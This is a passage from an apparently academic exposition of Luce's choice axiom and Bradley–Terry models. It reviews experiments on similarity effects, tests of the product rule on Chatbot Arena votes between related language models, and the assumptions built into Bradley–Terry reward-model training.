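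The product rule fails by the same amount in every row, with a cycle sum of ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59. Strong transitivity fails only when z is close to the pair in overall appeal without lying between them. Moderate transitivity holds in every row. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes it as the less studied version. An experimenter who tests only for transitivity could therefore miss a large failure of the Bradley–Terry formula.

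The theory also makes predictions for larger menus. When x, y and z are all available and z has a weight of 10, the weights add up to 21. The person first notices one of z's features with probability 10/21, and then chooses z. With probability 8/21 they first notice a feature that x and y share, which eliminates z, and they then choose x two thirds of the time. Adding the probabilities of all the ways each option can be chosen gives 0.349 for x, 0.175 for y and 0.476 for z. Adding y to a menu of x and z therefore reduces x's share from 0.5 to 0.349, but z's only from 0.5 to 0.476.

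Other theories produce the same pattern without features. In a nested logit with strengths of 10, 9 and 10, putting x and y in a group with λ of about 0.15 gives exactly the same three pair probabilities, and gives z a share of 0.485 on the full menu. Noise can do it too. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, work out Thurstone's model for the case where all impressions have the same spread σ but those of i and j have a correlation of ρ. The probability that i wins is then

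Φ((s(i) − s(j)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))).

When two options are alike, whatever makes one seem unusually good on a given occasion probably does the same for the other. This shared noise cancels when the two are compared, so the better option wins more reliably. A correlation of 0.75 between their noise terms halves the spread of the difference, which doubles the gap between their scores relative to that spread. The correlation would have to be about 0.98 to reproduce the direct probability of 0.667 for x over y, when their scores alone imply 0.526.

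### Experiments with menus of different sizes

Comparing choices from small and large menus takes a lot of data. Luce estimated in 1959 that a reliable test of the constant-ratio rule would need samples of several thousand. With Debreu's numbers, if the odds of Debussy over one Beethoven doubled from 1.5 to 3 on the larger menu, about 90 choices from each menu would be enough for the change to equal two standard errors. If the odds rose by only 10%, it would take about 4,400 choices from each menu.

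The early evidence came from studies of hearing rather than preference. In 1957, Clarke tested the constant-ratio rule on confusions between speech sounds. Listeners heard a sound through noise and tried to identify it from a list of possible sounds, which served as the menu. If the rule holds, the proportions of each mistake on a long list predict those on a shorter one. These predictions worked well, which supported the axiom on menus. The result did not concern the product rule, because listeners were not choosing the best sound.

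Luce's choice model fit the results of an experiment on loudness less well. Two undergraduates assigned eight sounds to eight categories, first under neutral conditions and then with payoffs that favoured some responses. Their answers departed substantially from Luce's model, especially with the payoffs, but not significantly from Thurstone's. Two listeners are too few for a general conclusion, though each gave many judgements.

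Tversky's 1972 experiments compared choices from pairs with choices from menus of three, so they also tested the axiom on menus. A small number of people repeatedly judged the number of dots in patterns and gave their preferences among college applicants and among gambles. The constant-ratio rule fit the dot judgments reasonably well. For the applicants and gambles, an extra option tended to take more choices from the option it resembled, as elimination by aspects predicts.

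That division fits Luce's reply to Debreu. Luce held that the axiom should apply to simple choices, and that we shouldn't expect it to hold when people break a decision into stages. Someone who first chooses between composers and then between conductors might obey the axiom at each stage and still violate it overall. This is a reasonable limit on a psychological theory if we can tell in advance which choices are simple. Otherwise, the only evidence that a choice was complex is that the axiom failed.

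In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood (2013) found the similarity effect and two other effects of the available options in simple visual judgements. Earlier evidence for effects of this kind had come mostly from consumer choices and other complicated decisions. The results make it hard to argue that the axiom fails only when people reason in stages about complicated products.

Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect in 1989. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, his participants were roughly indifferent between cameras offered in pairs. One camera was expensive and good, one was cheap and poor, and one was in between in both price and quality. When all three were offered, people chose the middle camera more often than either of the others. Pair probabilities near 1/2 satisfy the product rule, so this is another violation of Luce's choice axiom that appears only when people choose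 from more than two options.

The other is the attraction effect, from a 1982 experiment by Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto. Adding an option that is similar to x but clearly worse makes people choose x more often. Luce's formula, the nested logit and elimination by aspects can't produce this effect, because under them an extra option never increases the share of an existing one. Rieskamp and colleagues also prove that elimination by aspects can't produce the compromise effect, and that a theory designed to explain compromise can't produce the similarity effect. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence against Luce's axiom than for any one replacement.

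### Experiments with pairs

Most laboratory work on similarity has used pairs, which test the product rule directly. The usual method, however, was to look for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, a much weaker requirement. Rieskamp and colleagues collect three early results:

| Experiment | Options | Triples that violated strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Coombs and Pruitt (1961) | Gambles for money, with different variances | 25% |
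| Griswold and Luce (1962) | Gambles for cigarettes | 26% |
| Rumelhart and Greeno (1971) | Celebrities to talk to for an hour | 46% |

Rieskamp and colleagues take these and other studies as overwhelming evidence that people violate strong transitivity. The percentages alone don't show this. If three options are exactly equal, every true pair probability is 1/2 and the condition holds. But the observed proportions will scatter around 1/2, and chance will determine which pair is the most lopsided. Leaving aside exact ties in the data, the observed proportions will violate strong transitivity in three out of four samples, however many comparisons there are per pair. A rate of 25% could come entirely from sampling error if enough of the gambles were nearly equal in appeal.

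The celebrity experiment provides better evidence, because David Rumelhart and James Greeno also fitted models to the choices. They asked 234 students to compare nine celebrities in all 36 pairs. Three were politicians, three were athletes and three were film stars, so each celebrity was clearly similar to two others from the same field. The Bradley–Terry formula, with eight free scores, fitted the choices badly, while Restle's formula, which lets shared features cancel, fitted them well. The Bradley–Terry fit tests the product rule, which failed in the pattern that similarity predicts.

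In 1969, Tversky and Edward Russo proved that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to the condition that if option a does at least as well as b against one opponent, it does so against every other. Both conditions hold exactly when each option can be given a single score, with its probability of being chosen rising with its own score and falling with its opponent's. This class of models is broader than those with a fixed link, because the probability need not depend only on the difference between the scores. They also ran an experiment in which people compared geometric figures for size. For a given difference in size, people found figures of similar shape easier to compare. A score for size alone cannot produce that result, so the experiment counts against the product rule for a simple judgement as well.

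Bakshi and colleagues list a 1963 experiment by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak as another early finding that people tell similar options apart more sharply in pairs. On that reading, the experiment also bears on the product rule rather than the constant-ratio rule. Bakshi and colleagues find the same tendency in votes between language models that are near-copies of each other.

In 1994, Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini reanalysed several earlier sets of paired choices to find out when violations occur. They argued that a small difference on one attribute makes people pay more attention to the others. If two jobs have almost the same salary, for example, the commute matters more. An example from a 1992 experiment by Mellers and others uses three gambles with nearly equal expected values:

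| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

The proportions were 0.59 for A over B, 0.72 for B over C and 0.51 for A over C. Strong transitivity requires at least 0.72 for A over C. The product rule requires odds of 1.44 × 2.57 = 3.70, or a probability of 0.79. B and C have similar chances of winning, so on Mellers and Biagini's account people attended to the prizes, which made B look much better than C. A differs from both B and C in chances and prizes, so neither attribute dominated those comparisons.

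These numbers violate even moderate transitivity, which requires at least 0.59. Elimination by aspects always satisfies moderate transitivity for pairs, so if the proportions are accurate, cancelling shared features isn't enough to explain them. Mellers and Biagini proposed instead that the weight on each attribute changes with the pair. The pattern appeared with and without real payments. Participants rated how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other, and Rieskamp and colleagues converted these ratings to choice proportions for their review, so the exact values should be treated with some caution.

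The real choices in Jerome Busemeyer's 1985 experiment violate the product rule around a loop of four options. Participants chose between a gamble, either safe or risky, and a sure amount, either a loss of 1 cent or a gain of 1 cent. Both gambles paid zero on average, but the standard deviation of the payoffs was 5 cents for the safe gamble and 50 cents for the risky one.

| Sure amount | Chose the safe gamble | Chose the risky gamble |
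|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 cent | 75% | 56% |
| Gain 1 cent | 30% | 50% |

The safe gamble did better than the risky one against the loss, but worse against the gain. No single score for each gamble can produce this reversal, whatever the link. If differences in score are log-odds, the odds around the loop from the safe gamble to the loss, the risky gamble, the gain and back should multiply to 1. The four odds are 3, 0.79, 1 and 2.33, and their product is 5.5.

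Busemeyer and James Townsend explained the result by differences in noise. A gap of 1 cent is easier to notice when the gamble varies by 5 cents than when it varies by 50. Choices that involve the safe gamble are therefore more decisive in both directions. The experiment shows that similarity isn't the only reason choices are more decisive for some pairs than for others.

### Pooled answers and repeated choices

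Rumelhart and Greeno pooled the answers of 234 people. When people have different preferences, pooled answers can show a similarity effect even if every individual obeys Luce's axiom. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate this with a car market where some buyers care mainly about price and others about comfort.

Suppose that half the buyers are thrifty, with strengths of 1 for a luxury car, 9 for a cheap car and 18 for an improved cheap car. The other half want comfort, with strengths of 9, 1 and 2. Both groups choose the improved cheap car over the original at odds of 2 to 1, so the pooled probability of that choice is 0.667. Against the luxury car, the pooled probabilities are 0.5 for the original cheap car and 0.565 for the improved one. From these two probabilities, the product rule would give the improved car only 0.565 against the original. The pooled preference between the two cheap cars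 is therefore stronger than their results against the luxury car imply, as it was for x and y under elimination by aspects.

The constant-ratio rule also fails in this market. Buyers offered only the luxury car and the original cheap car choose each equally often. When all three cars are available, 39% choose the luxury car and 20% choose the original cheap car, so the odds of the first over the second rise from 1 to 1.9. Luce's axiom describes a single chooser, so a defender can fairly say that this market doesn't violate it. But a company that fits one set of strengths to all its customers will still make wrong predictions.

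An obvious remedy is to ask one person the same question many times. According to Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the answers must then be independent, so that one choice doesn't influence the next, and the process behind them must stay the same throughout. Both assumptions are hard to guarantee in a laboratory.

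Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent. If each answer has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further answer, 20 answers contain about as much information about a choice probability as 7 independent ones. The true standard error is then about 1.7 times the value used in an ordinary test, which treats the answers as independent. Such a test will therefore find too many violations of the product rule.

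Dropping these assumptions altogether isn't practical. Five gambles make ten pairs, and 20 repetitions of each pair give 200 yes-or-no answers, which can form 2²⁰⁰ different sequences. If each round of ten comparisons is independent of the other rounds, the number of free probabilities falls to 1,023, still far too many for an ordinary experiment. If every answer is independent, only ten remain, one for each pair. Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore recommend placing decoy questions between all the comparisons, not only between repetitions of the same pair.

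Decoys make it harder to remember earlier answers, but a person's tastes or methods of choosing can still change. In a 2001 experiment by John Hey, 53 people made the same 100 choices between gambles in each of five sessions. They changed 11% of their answers between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two, which suggests that some of them were still working out how to choose. A person who attends to price in early sessions and comfort in later ones produces the same totals as the mixed group of car buyers. The product rule would then fail for the totals even if it held in every session. Testing the rule within each session would avoid this problem, but each session has far fewer answers, so the standard errors would be larger.

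## Tests on Chatbot Arena votes and other large records

Chatbot Arena has collected far more choices than most laboratory studies of similar options, which used a few options and at most a few hundred people. A visitor to the site types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed language models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. The site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to these votes and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. Since every menu has two answers, researchers can use the votes to test the product rule, but not to test whether the odds between two models would stay the same if a third answer were available.

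### Whether any scores fit the votes

Xing started from 57,477 Arena comparisons between 64 models. He left out ties, which made up 31% of the total, and kept only pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group contained the 32 models and 74 pairs mentioned earlier, with 15,001 votes.

The cyclic part of the log-odds, which no scores can represent, was 4.2% of the total. In the 2,000 records that Xing simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, this share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in about 0.8% of them (p = 0.008). A standard likelihood-ratio test gave a similar p-value of 0.007.

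The misfit is small, though. Xing measures it as loss in bits per vote, where predicting an even chance every time gives a loss of 1 bit. Using the best-fitting scores instead of each pair's own vote share adds 0.0034 bits. He also proves that when log-odds are small, this increase (in natural logarithms) is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part, which gives 0.0038 bits here. Much of the increase is sampling error, and a rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits. By the one-eighth rule, that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.085 in the log-odds, or 2 percentage points for an evenly matched pair.

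The result also depends on how ties are counted. If Xing counts each tie as half a win for both models, p rises to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant when he also includes pairs with few votes. He attributes this to dilution, because half wins pull all the log-odds towards zero. No single triangle of models stands out. His simulated votes are independent, but real votes may not be, since one visitor can vote many times, and this dependence could account for some of the excess.

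### Votes between related models

A non-zero cycle sum shows that three log-odds disagree, but not which of them is out of line. Bakshi and colleagues therefore brought in outside information. Language models come in families of near-copies, and the theories of similarity described earlier predict that votes between near-copies will be more lopsided than their scores imply. The researchers used public names and documentation to label each pair as related or unrelated before they looked at any votes. They then fitted

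log-odds of a over b = k · (s(a) − s(b))

to an Arena log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The multiplier k measures decisiveness, meaning how steeply a pair's log-odds rise with its score gap. It is 1 for unrelated pairs and takes one value for each kind of related pair. The Bradley–Terry model requires it to be 1 for all of them. Votes can't identify a separate k for every pair, but they can identify three.

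| Relation | Example | Pairs | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and of June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

These figures leave out ties, and the older ones cover the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 other votes. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against opponents they shared imply 60.3%. The sampling error in the 64.7% figure is about half a percentage point.

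The researchers repeated this comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents. Among unrelated pairs, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of log-odds implied by the shared opponents, almost exactly the slope of 1 that the product rule requires. The slopes were 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from one lab. This check needs no multipliers and uses separate votes for the direct and indirect figures, so the way the scores are fitted is unlikely to explain the result.

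Votes in the 2023–24 log had 1.71 times the variance expected of independent votes. Either dependence between votes or other failures of the product rule could cause this. Even after the researchers divided their test statistic by 1.71, the three multipliers fitted far better than Bradley–Terry.

### Ties, launch dates and newer votes

Voters called a tie more often between related models (44% of comparisons between versions and 43% between sizes) than between unrelated models (35%). Counting ties as half wins therefore hides some of the effect. A model that wins 60% of the decisive votes scores 55.6% if 44% of all votes are ties, but 56.5% if 35% are. A better method treats a tie as a third outcome with its own probability, which can be higher for related models. The table compares these treatments with several other checks on the 2023–24 votes.

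| Check | Versions | Sizes | One lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| New score for every model each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Prompts weighted to match unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The multiplier for versions clearly depends on the treatment of ties, though it stays above 1. Arena shows a new model very often just after its launch, frequently against its predecessor, so if voters' standards drift, relatives could look different for reasons unrelated to similarity. In the two checks on timing, however, the effect doesn't shrink when each model gets a new score every week, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99.

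The 2025 data are a weaker test, with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. The three multipliers jointly differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004). With the same minimum of 50 decisive votes per pair as before, the separate intervals are 0.97 to 2.37 for versions, 1.01 to 1.45 for sizes and 1.00 to 1.34 for one lab. The newer votes are therefore consistent with the older ones but would not by themselves have established the effect for any one relation.

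Arena also chooses which models to pair. MultiPref, a dataset of human ratings, avoids this problem because its designers compared every pair of six models about 500 times. Its multipliers are 1.47 for sizes (0.83 to 2.37) and 1.11 for one lab (0.93 to 1.31). Both are above 1, but the first comes from a single pair of models, and both intervals include 1.

### Rankings and head-to-head predictions

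The multipliers hardly affect the leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues added them to the statistical model for the 2023–24 votes, along with separate tie rates for related models, scores changed by an average of 2.2 chess rating points and by at most 8. No two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores.

Predictions improve more for votes between relatives. On held-out votes of this kind, plain Bradley–Terry scores gave log-odds about 9% too close to zero, and the multipliers roughly halved this error. But most of the overall gain in predicting votes came from the tie rates.

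To test whether the correction works on new models, the researchers estimated it from the 2023–24 votes and held it fixed. They then fitted scores to 2025 votes between unrelated models only, and used these scores with the fixed correction to predict votes between related models. The correction improved predictions of the winner by 0.0002 bits per vote, with an interval from −0.0042 to 0.0024, so the test was inconclusive. The fixed multipliers were also somewhat too large. The best single multiplier for related models in the 2025 data was 1.11, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.28.

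A larger gain was hardly possible. Related models in this test typically differed by about half a unit of log-odds, so a 10% error in that difference is 0.05 units. By Xing's one-eighth rule, an error of that size adds about 0.0004 bits per vote to the prediction loss. It still changes the predicted win rate by about a percentage point, which could matter to a lab deciding whether a new version is an improvement.

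Such a lab would do better to compare the two versions directly. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 decisive votes between them were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many there were, because the product rule gives the wrong win rate for the pair. These figures assume that the fitted multipliers are right.

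### Correlated noise, limited attention or pooled prompts

Bakshi and colleagues interpret the multipliers through Thurstone's model with correlated noise, in which the noise that two relatives share cancels when voters compare them. If ρ is the correlation for a related pair and ρ₀ is the correlation for unrelated pairs, the formula given earlier implies

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

If unrelated models have no correlation, multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. If unrelated models have a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible when labs train on much of the same text, the figures become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44. The votes determine only the ratio. (The correlations are approximate anyway, because the formula assumes normal noise and the researchers fitted the multipliers with the logistic link.)

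PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, gives more direct evidence of shared noise. Its 1,396 participants wrote prompts and rated two to four answers on the same screen, each on a scale from 1 to 100. After subtracting each model's average rating, Bakshi and colleagues found that ratings had a correlation of 0.50 for two versions of the same model, 0.27 for two sizes of the same model, 0.33 for other pairs of models from the same lab, and 0.14 for unrelated models. The figure for versions comes from only two pairs of models.

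The text of the answers also predicts decisiveness. In the 2025 votes, decisiveness was 12% higher for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and the family labels added almost no information once the researchers allowed for wording. In a set of votes from mid-2024, similar formatting was the best predictor, and the labels still added some information. In both sets, similarity of wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning did. These are only associations, since models from one family tend to write alike and may share other features that affect the votes.

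Xing attributes the failure of the product rule to limited attention. In his model, the log-odds of a vote equal the quality gap that a careful rater would see, times an attention multiplier, plus any bias towards one answer. The multiplier is small when the difference is hard to notice. If near-copies are the hardest answers to tell apart, votes between them should be less decisive than their scores imply, but Bakshi and colleagues found that they are more decisive.

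On the attention account, part of the effect could arise because inattentive voters call ties, leaving only people who looked closely among the decisive votes. Relatives do tie more often, but if this were the whole explanation, counting ties as half wins should remove the effect, and it only reduces it. A better defence of the account is that similar answers may be easier to compare, because a reader can go straight to the differences. Attention multipliers would then be larger for near-copies. Xing's model allows this because it doesn't specify which pairs get more attention, but for the same reason votes alone can't confirm it.

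Pooling different prompts could produce either pattern even if no single vote involved correlated noise or inattention. Suppose one model beats another 90% of the time on coding prompts and 10% of the time on poems. If half the prompts are of each kind, each model wins half the votes, and someone might wrongly conclude that voters could hardly tell the two apart.

Pooling can also make comparisons between related models look more decisive than the product rule implies, as in the earlier car market example. Suppose a new version of a model beats the old one at odds of 2 to 1 on every prompt. Against an unrelated model, the old version wins at 4 to 1 on half the prompts and loses at 4 to 1 on the rest, so it wins 50% overall. The new version's odds against that model are 8 to 1 on the first half and 1 to 2 on the second, so it wins 61% overall. The product rule then implies that the new version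 beats the old one 61% of the time, but the actual figure is 67%.

To test this, Bakshi and colleagues sorted the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers rose to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for one lab, so differences between broad topics don't explain the effect. It might still come from differences within a topic or between voters, but this can't be checked with the Arena data because voters judge each prompt only once.

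### Menus of three answers

Testing the choice axiom itself requires choices among more than two options. Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to pick the best of two or three answers to a prompt. The answers came from eight other models responding to 200 Arena prompts, and the four judges made 138,400 choices in total.

In each design, the judges chose among three answers: one from a model, one from an outsider, and one from either a relative of the first model or an unrelated model about as strong as the relative. Under Luce's axiom, the log-odds of choosing the outsider over the first model should be the same in both cases. If near-copies compete mainly with each other, these log-odds should be higher when the relative is present.

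They were higher by 0.10 on average, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.16. A shift of that size would change even odds to about 1.1 to 1. All four judges showed a positive shift, as did 51 of the 64 combinations of judge and design. The researchers varied the order of the answers, but that alone doesn't remove position effects. If a judge sometimes picks the first answer regardless of its content, the odds can still shift when the relative and the unrelated model differ in strength. Matching the two for strength removes most of this bias.

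These figures pool choices over prompts, which can violate the constant-ratio rule even if every choice obeys Luce's formula. Suppose that two relatives each have strength 3 and an outsider has strength 1 on half the prompts, while the relatives each have strength 1 and the outsider has strength 3 on the other half. An unrelated model has strength 2 on every prompt. On any one prompt, the odds of choosing the outsider over the first relative are the same whichever model gives the third answer. Over all prompts, however, those odds are 1 when the third answer comes from the unrelated model and 1.18 when it comes from the second relative.

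When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was 0.12 for the judges GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, with intervals that excluded zero. It was slightly negative for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5, with intervals that included zero. Related models also tended to do well on the same prompts, as in the example, so much of the pooled shift may come from differences between prompts. This matters little for an overall leaderboard, whose scores also pool prompts, but it matters a great deal for the axiom as a claim about single choices.

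Bakshi and colleagues used a nested logit to estimate, from each judge's choices between two answers, how much related answers compete with each other. They then used the estimates to predict choices among three answers. The nested logit predicted these choices worse than Luce's formula for three of the four judges.

The people in PRISM also chose from menus of up to four answers, if we count the highest-rated answer as the choice. Adding a second version of a model to the menu raised the log-odds of choosing a model outside the pair over the first version by 0.17 (interval −0.06 to 0.39). The shift was close to zero when the added model was a different size of the same model or another model from the same lab. Only the pair Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 showed a clear effect, with a shift of 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69).

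### Repeated choices by language models, and games

The pairwise model can also be tested on choices made by language models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between the items in every pair from a set of 50. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit.

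The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, so a failure counts against more than the logistic link. They estimated a link from the data and used it to simulate how large the violations would be by chance. The real violations were larger in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when the researchers analyzed each question wording and option order separately, so a fixed preference for the first option doesn't explain them. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

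Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent orderings and uses a different one each time. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted new choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. However, in eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fitted mixture had effectively one component, so mixing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

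Records of games also contain violations. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites failures of transitivity among Go-playing programs and in human chess results. Such failures may be concentrated at certain levels of skill. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier research on a wide range of games that found many cycles among players of medium skill, few among weak players and fewer still among the strongest.

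In other games, players have a clear order but the product rule still fails. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo scores can misrepresent even some simple games of this kind. Their rating method predicted results in real games considerably better than Elo did.

The paper on social choice also warns that near-copies can distort ratings. For example, in the made-up record from earlier, a beat b 30–10, b beat c 30–10, and a and c split their comparisons 20–20, so a had 50 wins and b had 40. If we add a copy of c that gets the same results against a and b, then a and b both have 70 wins and therefore equal Bradley–Terry scores. With a second copy, b leads by 100 wins to 90, although a still beats b three times in four. If the product rule held, adding copies would leave the relative scores of a and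 b unchanged.

### How many votes a test needs

Economists have tested Luce's axiom on larger menus since 1977, usually by checking whether the fitted scores change when they remove an option. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) describes simulations by other researchers in which data that obeyed the axiom often failed these tests, even when the samples were enormous, and data that violated it often passed.

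Seshadri and Ugander ask how many choices the best possible test would need to detect any departure of a given size. If the test covers every menu that n options can form, the number grows at least exponentially with n. For pairs alone, their lower bound is proportional to n/δ², where δ is the size of the departure. Doubling the number of options from 20 to 40 doubles the bound for pairs, but multiplies the bound for all menus by about 860. The bounds contain unknown constants, so they don't give a number of votes.

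These bounds describe the worst case, in which the tester has no idea where the axiom might fail. The test based on the three multipliers for related models is much narrower. It needs fewer votes to detect the failure expected from similarity, but it could miss a failure unrelated to model families.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, construct a test of the model for paired comparisons. With n options and m comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure from the model that the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nm), which is the best possible rate. They measure departure as, roughly, the typical gap between the true pair probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model. With ten times as many comparisons per pair, or ten times as many options, the test can detect a departure about a third as large. More options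 help because small failures across many pairs add up. With a large enough record, the test will therefore reject the formula even if its predictions are only slightly wrong.

The theory doesn't give the exact cut-off for rejecting the formula, so Makur and Singh also describe a way to find it from the data. They look for a cycle of results in the record, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, and replace it with the reverse cycle. The product rule makes the two cycles equally likely, so if the formula is true, many such replacements produce records just as probable as the original. If the original record fits the formula worse than 95% of the records made this way, the test rejects the formula. In sports, they also shuffle home and away matches between the same two teams, because the basic formula has no term for home advantage.

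## What a Bradley–Terry reward model assumes about its raters

The product rule fails in Arena votes, but it may still hold for reward models, which compare answers to the same prompt instead of pooling votes over many prompts. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that reward models have a similar problem. Whether they do depends on how people choose between two answers, and the standard training method makes several assumptions about that.

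### The training step

Each training record contains a prompt, an answer that a rater chose and an answer that the rater rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces one number, r(x,y), for an answer y to a prompt x. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this number usually comes from the network's state at the end of the answer. The training program calculates the number for both answers and then computes the loss

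−log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to other records.

The quantity inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. The losses over all the records sum to the negative log probability of the whole dataset, so minimizing that sum is maximum likelihood estimation, as when fitting chess scores. Here, though, a network computes the scores from the text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared.

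If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. If raters compare the same two answers many times and choose a over b 75% of the time, the average loss is lowest when a leads by 1.10, the log-odds of a over b. But if one rater compares them once, the loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead grows, and only limits on the network and the length of training keep that lead finite.

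The predicted log-odds are differences between scores, so they add up along any chain of answers to the same prompt, as the product rule requires. This is true for any function r, so neither a larger network nor more data can produce predictions that violate the rule. The rule holds because the network scores each answer without using the other. A network that took both answers as input and returned a probability could violate it.

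Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, and these comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between their scores unchanged, so the loss stays the same. If a poem scores 3 on one prompt and a piece of code scores 2 on another, the scores therefore don't show that the poem is the better answer. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would relate these constants to one another. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that restricting raters to same-prompt comparisons has no inherent advantage.

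### Which assumptions come from the product rule

The loss contains several assumptions about raters, and the product rule accounts for only some of them.

| Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| One score per answer carries all that matters | Product rule |
| Raters judge every pair with equal decisiveness | Product rule |
| Pooled raters behave like one rater | Product rule, applied to pooled choices |
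| Other answers on the screen do not matter | Constant-ratio rule |
| The order of the two answers does not matter | No term for position in the likelihood |
| Judgements are independent | Multiplying the probabilities of all records |
| There are no ties | Only two possible outcomes per record |

One score can combine several qualities, such as accuracy and friendliness, if raters weigh them the same way in every comparison. It can't if raters give accuracy more weight when both answers are equally friendly. The laboratory subjects chose between gambles in this way, giving more weight to the prizes when the chances of winning were similar.

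Equal decisiveness means a score gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of winning in every pair. If a difficult prompt halves the log-odds for all its pairs, its answers' scores are half as large and the product rule still holds. The rule generally fails if decisiveness differs between pairs of answers to the same prompt.

Sun and colleagues describe one way a population of raters could satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer has a fixed score, to which each rater adds a personal bias. The rater always chooses the answer with the higher total, so they never change their mind about a pair, and the only randomness is in which rater judges it. The formula holds if the difference between a rater's two biases has the same logistic distribution for every pair. This is true whenever the biases are independent and have Gumbel distributions with the same spread.

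On this account, the choice probabilities come from disagreement between raters, so disagreement alone is not evidence against the model. Sun and colleagues note that randomness within each judgement leads to the same formula. Some participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their answers after three days, which suggests that at least some of the randomness is within individual judgements.

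The assumption that the biases are independent is harder to defend. A rater who dislikes long answers will be biased against all of them, so when this rater compares two long answers, the shared part of the bias cancels and the choice depends more on the answers' other qualities. If raters differ in how much they dislike length, a better long answer will beat a worse long answer more reliably than the two answers' results against short answers imply. This is another case of the similarity effect, in which the near-copies are answers rather than language models.

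### Pooling raters who all obey the model

Pooling raters can break the product rule even if no raters have opposite preferences. Suppose half the raters obey the model and choose a over b, and b over c, each with probability 0.9. Their odds of choosing a over c are then 9 × 9 = 81, a probability of 0.988. The other half are indifferent between all three answers.

| | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|
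| Decisive raters | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| Indifferent raters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled raters | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.744 |
| Product rule applied to pooled p(a,b) and p(b,c) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.845 |

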